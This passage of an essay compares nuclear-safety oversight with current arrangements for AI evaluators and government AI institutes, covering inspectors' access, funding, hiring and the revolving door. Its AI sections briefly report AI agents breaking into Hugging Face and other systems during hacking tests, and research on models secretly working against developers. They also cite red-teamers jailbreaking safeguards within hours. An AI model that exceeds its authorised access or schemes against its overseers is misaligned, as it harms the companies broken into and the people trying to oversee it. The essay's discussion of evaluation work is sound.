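In 1973 the AEC took safety research away from Shaw, who soon left. The next year Congress abolished the AEC. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its laboratories and development programmes went to a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy. Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the split. Another was that after the oil embargo of 1973, Presidents Nixon and then Ford wanted a single agency to develop every kind of energy, and it made little sense for that agency to license reactors too.

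The NRC gained commissioners whose only job was regulation, a staff of about 2,000 and a research office required by law. It did not get the national laboratories, so it had to hire their scientists by contract, while the agency that promoted nuclear power remained their main employer. Because the NRC bought this expertise, it could lose it quickly when budgets fell. It spent roughly $200 million a year on research around 1980, but after Congress cut spending in later decades, that fell to about a quarter as much by the late 1990s.

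The NRC inherited its staff from the AEC. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Much the same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where it did little harm. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, had pressed his superiors about that incident and finally met two commissioners six days before the accident in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived at the NRC.

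After the accident the NRC grew to more than 3,000 people and put resident inspectors at every plant. They work there all year, and the NRC limits how long each can stay at one site so that inspectors don't get too friendly with the operators. Under NRC rules, a plant must give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

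Critics have accused the NRC of capture, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it regulates. In 1987 a House subcommittee published a report called *NRC Coziness with Industry*. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had wanted to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

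Other people complain that a separate regulator is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity, so it has every reason to reject applications. Congress partly agreed, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide most applications within 18 months, and he dismissed one of its commissioners. Separating a regulator from developers does not protect it from a government that wants more development.

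Japan is the better evidence for separating regulation from development. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated through it every few years without becoming specialists. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the agency lacked independence and knowledge, and that the operators, who knew far more than the officials, had captured them. Japan then created a separate regulator and, in 2014, merged a body of technical experts into it. Moving the same officials to a new agency would have addressed only the lack of independence.

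### Making the industry pay

A regulator can be separate from the industry it oversees and still get its funding from that industry. Since 1991, American law has required licence holders to cover most or all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, apart from some excluded items. In recent years, companies applying for a licence have paid about $300 an hour for staff to review their applications. Licence holders also pay an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor.

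The way the NRC's fees are set up removes most of the danger that the companies paying them will capture the agency. The fees go to the Treasury, Congress decides what the NRC may spend, and a plant that dislikes an inspector can't withhold payment or switch to another regulator. The companies instead apply pressure through politics, by lobbying for lower fees.

A less obvious fault of fees is that when some reactors close, the rest have to pay more. Suppose 100 reactors share a regulator's fixed costs of $500 million, so each pays $5 million. If 20 close, the other 80 pay $6.25 million each, and their owners will ask the regulator to cut its spending even though their plants are getting older and need more attention. Fees also can't easily pay for work on a technology that nobody has licensed yet, so in 2019 Congress excluded the cost of preparing rules for new kinds of reactor from the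 amount the NRC must recover through fees.

### Inspectors on loan

Kemeny's commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators had already begun to, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has several hundred staff, many of them on loan from the operators for a year or two.

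About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other plants, so a maintenance manager from one company watches the maintenance at another. The team grades the plant, and INPO announces the grade privately to the assembled chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when it sets premiums. The visitors also go home with ideas for their own plants. This is a clever way to divide talent, because nobody has to leave a development or operating career to spend two years on safety.

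The record since then is good. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants also ran for far more of the year. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the NRC was tightening its rules over the same period and operators were gaining experience.

The institute's influence was clearer at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the company that ran the plant changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, executives from other utilities supported INPO, and the company's top two executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who recounts the case in his 1994 history of INPO, thought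 that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it.

It also worked because the operators were mostly regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. They also feared that an accident at the worst plant would close the best, a shared risk reflected in the title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports from the public on the theory that employees will speak more frankly if the reports are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse to release its copies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether INPO is too lenient with its members. INPO also failed to prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

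### Inside the lab or outside it

Like the AEC's reactor researchers, safety teams at frontier labs know the technology firsthand but depend on its developer. Outside evaluators can criticize more bluntly, but they depend on permission. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the section on AI systems automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model the next month, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

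As an invented example, suppose a company's own team notices 80% of serious faults and gets 30% of those fixed, while an outside group notices 30% and gets 90% of those fixed because it can go to the press. The inside team gets 24% of all serious faults fixed and the outside group 27%. If they work independently, together they get about 45% fixed. Evaluators who work inside the company but answer to somebody else might notice 60% and get 70% of those fixed, or 42% of the total, without any help from the company's team. An embedded evaluator is meant to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom, as the NRC's resident inspectors do.

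In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

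Negotiating the terms took longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible in the later talks.

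On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they assess. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

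Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company has three levels of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest level, which requires it to get approval before publishing.

OpenAI announced its outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce will check how good the company's alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

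| | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspector at a reactor | Whatever regular employees can, by law | Inspection reports, without the plant's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | About what risk-assessment staff can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings, less narrowly defined redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, less confidential material, and nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
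| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, and safety documents | Results on released models only, less redactions |

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access, which lasts six weeks from early December, is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and rules on each request for more access, though Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. The blogger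 thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, since it plans a broader assessment with Transluce early in 2027, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text of Transluce's first report. A pilot is a reasonable way to start with a technology this secret, but OpenAI promised employee-like access before it had worked out the terms.

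Redactions can matter as much as access. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the evidence would help others go faster. His reason is a good one, because facts that reveal a danger can also show others how to develop the technology, but withholding them means the public has to trust METR.

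Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who read about the case may keep quiet either way. Since 1978 federal law has specifically protected nuclear plant workers from dismissal for reporting safety problems to the regulator.

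Money raises the same difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first named evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a lab should be embedded there. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either. Donors therefore have to cover the evaluators' salaries, and may later decide to stop.

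A fee like the NRC's would be better than either arrangement. If a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue paid 0.1% of it into a public fund, the $50 million a year would be enough for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each, and a public body could decide where they worked. The government would need staff able to judge the evaluators' work, and the national AI institutes could provide them. An institute like INPO, with inspectors on loan from rival labs, would be harder to set up because AI companies compete fiercely and an inspector from Google would learn commercially valuable information at OpenAI.

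Even with the money, finding enough people would be hard. Placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36, one more than METR's entire staff of 35 earlier in 2026. They couldn't easily divide their time either, because Anthropic's agreement requires the embedded team to keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who are working with the company on something else.

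## Recruiting technical experts into government

A government that wants to check what AI companies say about their models has to hire from the same small group of people as the companies and the independent evaluators. Britain and the United States each announced an institute for this purpose in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, which has changed its name twice, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

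The British institute is much larger, though the usual figures exaggerate the difference. A New York Times report from May 2026, which The Indian Express reprinted, says it has about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. The American centre gets $10 million a year, but the £360 million must cover several years. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, because it also counts a $10 million loan that the American centre can spend over two years.

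Official statements broadly support these figures. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, so its total staff is probably larger than the newspaper figure. Transformer estimates the institute has more than three times as many people as the American centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. At a House hearing in July 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources.

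### Pay and hiring rules

British civil service pay is normally too low for a competitive offer to an AI researcher, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advertisement for the institute, lists a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the highest level, for a total of £145,000. The employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base, so it is worth about £20,000 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be worth on the whole salary.

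Apart from senior leaders, nobody at the institute earns more than £145,000 (about $195,000), which is less than half of METR's top advertised salary. The institute therefore depends on people who will give up even more pay than METR's recruits do. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions.

The institute could afford to pay more. A hundred technical staff at the top rate would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of its budget. The obstacle is probably political, since the prime minister earns about £170,000 and ministers would have to explain why a 25-year-old engineer gets more.

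The American centre is so much smaller because its budget of $10 million a year can't pay for many experts. Salary limits can't explain the difference, since the ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, almost the same as the British maximum. The centre has also attracted very able people, including Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback and led the centre's work on AI safety.

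Both governments try to reduce the sacrifice by offering "tours of duty", in which an expert serves for a couple of years and then returns to industry. Someone who gives up $1 million a year can perhaps manage that for two years but not twenty. The drawback is turnover. If an institute has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, it needs 50 recruits a year, and if each takes six months to learn the job, a quarter of staff time is spent learning. If they stay for five years, it needs 20 recruits a year and a tenth of staff time is spent learning.

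Rules on nationality and security also limit whom governments can hire. According to the AI Security Institute, the usual security checks require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the strictest check usually requires ten, though some jobs need no vetting. An American, Xander Davies, leads the institute's team that tries to break through models' safeguards. With few exceptions, US agencies hire only citizens, which excludes many researchers who work in American AI.

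American agencies can avoid slow hiring by borrowing people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them take staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four, while the staff remain employed by their home institution. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny used the law to bring Benjamin Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. A major investor in Anthropic funded the centre, and critics saw a conflict of interest because the staff Matheny hired went on to support policies that Anthropic favoured. Even if those policies were good, donors who pay for much of the training in a field also influence whom a government can borrow.

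### Access, publication and secure funding

A public institute can offer recruits some kinds of access that a company can't. An Anthropic employee sees Anthropic's unreleased models, while a government tester may see those of several competing companies and learn from intelligence agencies what attackers are trying to do. In its 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10". Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

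These attractions matter because money doesn't decide every career. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that some researchers can get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the most sought-after have often chosen an employer for its values. It describes Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI's robotics division because of the company's deal with the Pentagon. A government can appeal to people like her, but it may put them off if its institute works closely with the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

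Access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because the model might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute's researchers still don't learn how companies train the leading models, so they may be able to show that a safeguard fails but not why.

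The American centre has access too. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies the centre works with. But the White House has made it a much less attractive employer. In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. The White House forced him out three days after he started, partly because of his time at Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2026) reposted. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

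The British institute has had an interim director since September 2025, so a temporary head need not be a disaster. Burns's dismissal is more worrying for recruitment. He was unacceptable because of the same experience that qualified him for the job, and anyone thinking of leaving a frontier lab for the centre now has reason to fear the same treatment.

In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Scientists who accept lower pay often do so because they want to publish, and time in government is harder to explain to a future employer without published work. The British institute publishes some of its research, including a study in *Science* of AI persuasion, but shares a lot of other work only with agencies and companies.

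The centre is moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there. By November, the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that closer ties will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think they may bring the centre influence and money. The second outcome is plausible, because politicians rarely listen to a small office inside a standards agency. Outsiders will not be able to tell which has happened until the centre publishes again.

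Congress has considered a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would make the centre more secure by writing it into law and allowing it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The extra $10 million would help, but the centre would still have about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget.

### What the British findings changed

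The clearest result of the British institute's work is that companies have fixed faults it found. Davies's team broke the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, got hacking advice out of it and told OpenAI. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and that some had led it to change its products.

Attacks have also become harder. In December 2025 the institute reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The companies were mostly responsible for this improvement and might have made it without a government tester, but someone outside had to measure it. Seven hours is still not very long for a determined attacker, and the institute has found serious gaps in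 every leading model it has tested.

There is less evidence that the institute has changed decisions about whether to release a model. It can't order a company to do anything. It published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, when Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model. Security experts cited the findings widely, and Transformer reports that the institute feeds its work into British regulation.

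The American government has intervened more forcefully, with little help from its experts. In June 2026 it put export controls on Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, though, a struggle between the president's advisers and several business leaders decided the outcome, and the tests had little influence. The centre's experts seem to have been good enough. In 2025 OpenAI credited the centre with finding a way to take over a session of its ChatGPT agent, and fixed the flaw within one business day. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their 2026 models list faults found by the British institute but none found by the American one. This may reflect the American centre's smaller staff, its lower standing or the companies' choice of what to mention.

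The European Union has gone furthest in giving its experts legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, after planning for about 140. Many of them promote AI research and innovation, so the 2025 count of the safety field included only 50 people from the office. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

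Recruitment is harder for the office than for the British institute. It offered many of its first technical specialists temporary contracts with a basic salary starting at around €4,000 a month, and it normally hires only EU citizens. The Commission has tried to compensate by paying contractors to develop tests and by setting up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. This is a sensible way to draw on experts the office can't afford to hire, but its own staff must be able to judge whether a contractor's test is sound, especially if a company challenges a fine in court. The office's powers are too new for anyone to know whether it has enough staff who can do this.

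### How Congress built an advisory office and closed it

Congress once had its own respected body of technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972 because it no longer wanted to depend on the president's officials for advice on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and missile defence. The office opened in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board and chose its major studies.

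By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, which is well over $40 million in today's money and several times what the American AI centre gets. It couldn't employ an expert on every subject, so for each large study a small staff team recruited an advisory panel of academics, company engineers, campaigners and others with a stake in the result. Contractors wrote background papers, and other outsiders criticised the drafts. The panel didn't have to approve the final report, so the staff didn't have to bargain over every sentence, and a company could give advice without controlling the conclusion.

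The office produced roughly 750 studies in this way. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1984 Ashton Carter, the physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The office refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper.

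Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about 1% of what Congress spent on its own operations, but it was easier to close than anything members used every day. Critics said that its studies often took a year or two, too long for legislators who had to vote next month, and that other bodies could do the same work. Some Republicans also remembered its missile defence paper and thought the office leaned towards the Democrats. Its studies mostly went to committees, so many newly elected members had never had its help. The House voted at one stage to keep a smaller version, but the final budget provided no money to continue, and the office closed in September 1995.

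After Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, its experts found other jobs, and replacing them took a long time. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began a few technology assessments in 2002 but did not set up a large science and technology team until 2019. Congress has never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. House Democrats proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

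Writing the American AI centre into law would help protect it from a hostile administration, as its supporters hope, because a president couldn't then abolish it with a memo. But the Office of Technology Assessment was established by law and had a bipartisan board and a good reputation, and a single budget vote was still enough to close it. For legislators to defend its budget, an advisory body probably needs to be useful to many of them every year, with quick answers as well as long studies.

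### Movement between government and companies

Several people with government experience joined or advised leading AI companies in 2026. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, went to OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, advises Anthropic.

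Christiano's move is the most relevant to technical expertise. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its safety committee. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he has left the AI centre but remains a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department. According to the article, he will not take part in government work on OpenAI, including tests of its models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined because he thinks AI could soon escape human control and that OpenAI could reduce this risk if it acts well, though he doesn't think the company or the industry is on track to do so.

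Experts who move from government to industry can improve oversight inside companies. A board member who has designed tests of dangerous models knows which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive. Movement from industry to government is just as useful. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, few of whom would have come if a government job had barred them from returning to industry.

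The case against is that the government loses scarce people and the companies gain influence over it. The American centre has few experts of Christiano's standing, and the government now can't have him work on one of the companies it most needs to understand. The White House has been losing advisers too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the planned departure of Thomas Lind, a senior adviser on cyber policy, as a further loss.

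The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, has identified over 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry. The count covers companies as varied as Amazon and Anthropic, and many of the officials may be lawyers or lobbyists with no technical training. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out. The list shows that companies value people who know the government, but not that any of them did a company favours while in office.

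Researchers have looked for such favours in other industries, with mixed results. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be weaker. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules if they later joined law firms that defend companies. This may be because tough enforcement demonstrated their skill, but the pattern didn't hold for lawyers based in Washington. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators, which is consistent with the recruits bringing useful knowledge.

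Lobbyists' clients also pay for connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues showed in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator earned about 24% less when that senator left office. They presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients had been paying for access to the senator.

An official's incentive to be tough probably depends on who can see their work. Judges, journalists and rival lawyers study a large fraud case, while hardly anyone checks the decision on an individual patent. AI testers who publish their results can impress a future employer by finding faults that others missed. If nobody outside sees the results, testers gain less by being thorough, and only a handful of companies are likely to hire them next. So the American centre's silence about its results may increase the risk of capture as well as make recruitment harder.

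Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the danger, but experts may lose money by following them. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the British institute, which he now chairs. The company's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion, so a stake worth £100,000 then could be worth up to £22 million now, before allowing for the new shares it has sold. Most experts would find it hard to accept a rule that made them sell, but a chairman who owned part of a company his staff tested would have no credibility.

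Partial restrictions are harder to manage. Matt Clifford, a British investor, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. According to the science minister's letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the job on 31 July. They judged the conflict manageable and agreed in August that Clifford could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. He resigned four days after the job was publicly announced in September. During a transition period until 6 November, the agency could not agree any partnerships with the company. The committee's chair still thought that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

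A long ban on joining industry would avoid such cases, but it would also drive away recruits. An official offered $1 million a year would lose that amount by waiting a year, which is more than five times the British institute's top salary. It seems better to require testers to disclose any job talks at once and stop testing that company's models, and to bar them from lobbying former colleagues after they leave. Taking testers off a company's models works only if someone else can take over the tests. A body with only one specialist in biological risks would have no one to test OpenAI's models for those risks while that specialist was discussing a job there.

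## Scientists who organise to govern their own field

Scientists sometimes begin to govern a dangerous technology before any official asks them to. A few colleagues at one laboratory discuss their worries, write them down and look for someone in power who will read them. If that works, the government may set up a committee or an agency, and some of the scientists go to work there. Many attempts never get that far, because a few people can write a warning in their evenings, but a lasting post needs money and authority.

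### The atomic scientists, 1944 to 1957

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. According to the Nuclear Museum, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say at a dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had dropped its own project, and he left. He seems to have been the only scientist to resign for reasons of conscience. His departure didn't slow the work, and it couldn't persuade colleagues to follow him because he had agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. He first gave his reasons in public forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He recalled that many colleagues had stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and that some who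 shared his doubts had feared for their careers.

Scientists could organise more easily in Chicago than at Los Alamos. Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had worked out how to make plutonium in reactors, and most of its job was over by the spring of 1945. Its scientists had time to think about what would happen next, while those at Los Alamos were rushing to finish the bomb.

One of them, the Nobel laureate James Franck, had joined the project on condition that he could present his views about using the bomb to someone senior in government. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan. The committee warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely and international control harder. Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see the secretary of war.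 Four days later the government's panel of scientific advisers, which included Oppenheimer, wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, he asked President Truman to rule out the use of atomic bombs in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, but Szilard softened it to win more support and never submitted the original. In the later version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which had 69 co-signers, he accepted that the country might use the bomb if Japan rejected surrender terms that the Allies had published in detail.

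Physicists carried the petition to the project's other sites. The Nuclear Museum reports that many people at Oak Ridge signed it before the army stopped its circulation on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Gest, who signed the petition, recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Oak Ridge was ready for it because people there already held meetings about the future of atomic energy. Edward Teller took the petition to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of collecting signatures.

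Szilard and his 69 co-signers were a tiny part of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and plant operators. Two petitions at Oak Ridge collected another 85 signatures. If the project had 5,000 scientists and engineers, which is a rough guess, the 155 signers were about 3% of them.

Support in Chicago was much stronger. The laboratory's director polled 150 scientists that July, and only 15% wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That option could describe anything from an explosion over empty land to the destruction of Hiroshima, so both sides could claim these voters. The petition reached the War Department at the start of August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

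After the atomic bombs were dropped, Manhattan Project scientists could talk in public. Their associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York joined in November 1945 to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and admitted people who hadn't worked on the bomb. It had roughly 3,000 members in 1946. Most of them kept their research jobs, so the federation probably moved the equivalent of far fewer than 3,000 full-time workers into governance.

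Scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy succeeded. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that could have put serving officers in charge of the new technology and threatened scientists with long prison terms for breaking secrecy. The House committee planned only one day of hearings. Scientists went to Washington, complained to reporters and explained nuclear physics to senators who would listen. The physicist Edward Condon became an adviser to the Senate committee that wrote a rival bill. Truman also cooled on the War Department's bill, which helped the scientists, and in August 1946 he signed the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission under five civilians.

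The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which a group of them started in Chicago in December 1945, is still published. The federation they created also still exists, and the Associated Press recently quoted one of its programme managers, who works on AI, about the American AI centre.

The scientists failed to stop the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki or the arms race. The new Atomic Energy Commission was civilian, but its main customer was the armed forces. In October 1949, its advisory committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. The United States had about ten atomic bombs in 1946 and about 5,500 by 1957.

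Rotblat meanwhile moved into medical physics and studied the fallout from bomb tests. In 1955 he helped Bertrand Russell publish a manifesto against nuclear war, which Einstein signed just before his death. It led to a meeting in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where 22 participants from ten countries, including three participants from the Soviet Union, discussed the dangers. The meeting grew into a regular series of Pugwash conferences. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that although Russell and Einstein wanted a world government, Pugwash was decentralised, with national groups that raised money and worked in their own ways.

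Pugwash gave American and Soviet scientists a way to exchange technical ideas when their governments barely trusted each other. In 1962 participants from both countries proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The governments discussed the idea but couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests. Rotblat's research on fallout contributed to the treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere.

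### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria that would copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of the biologists wondered what would happen if a strain with a cancer virus's genes escaped from the lab.

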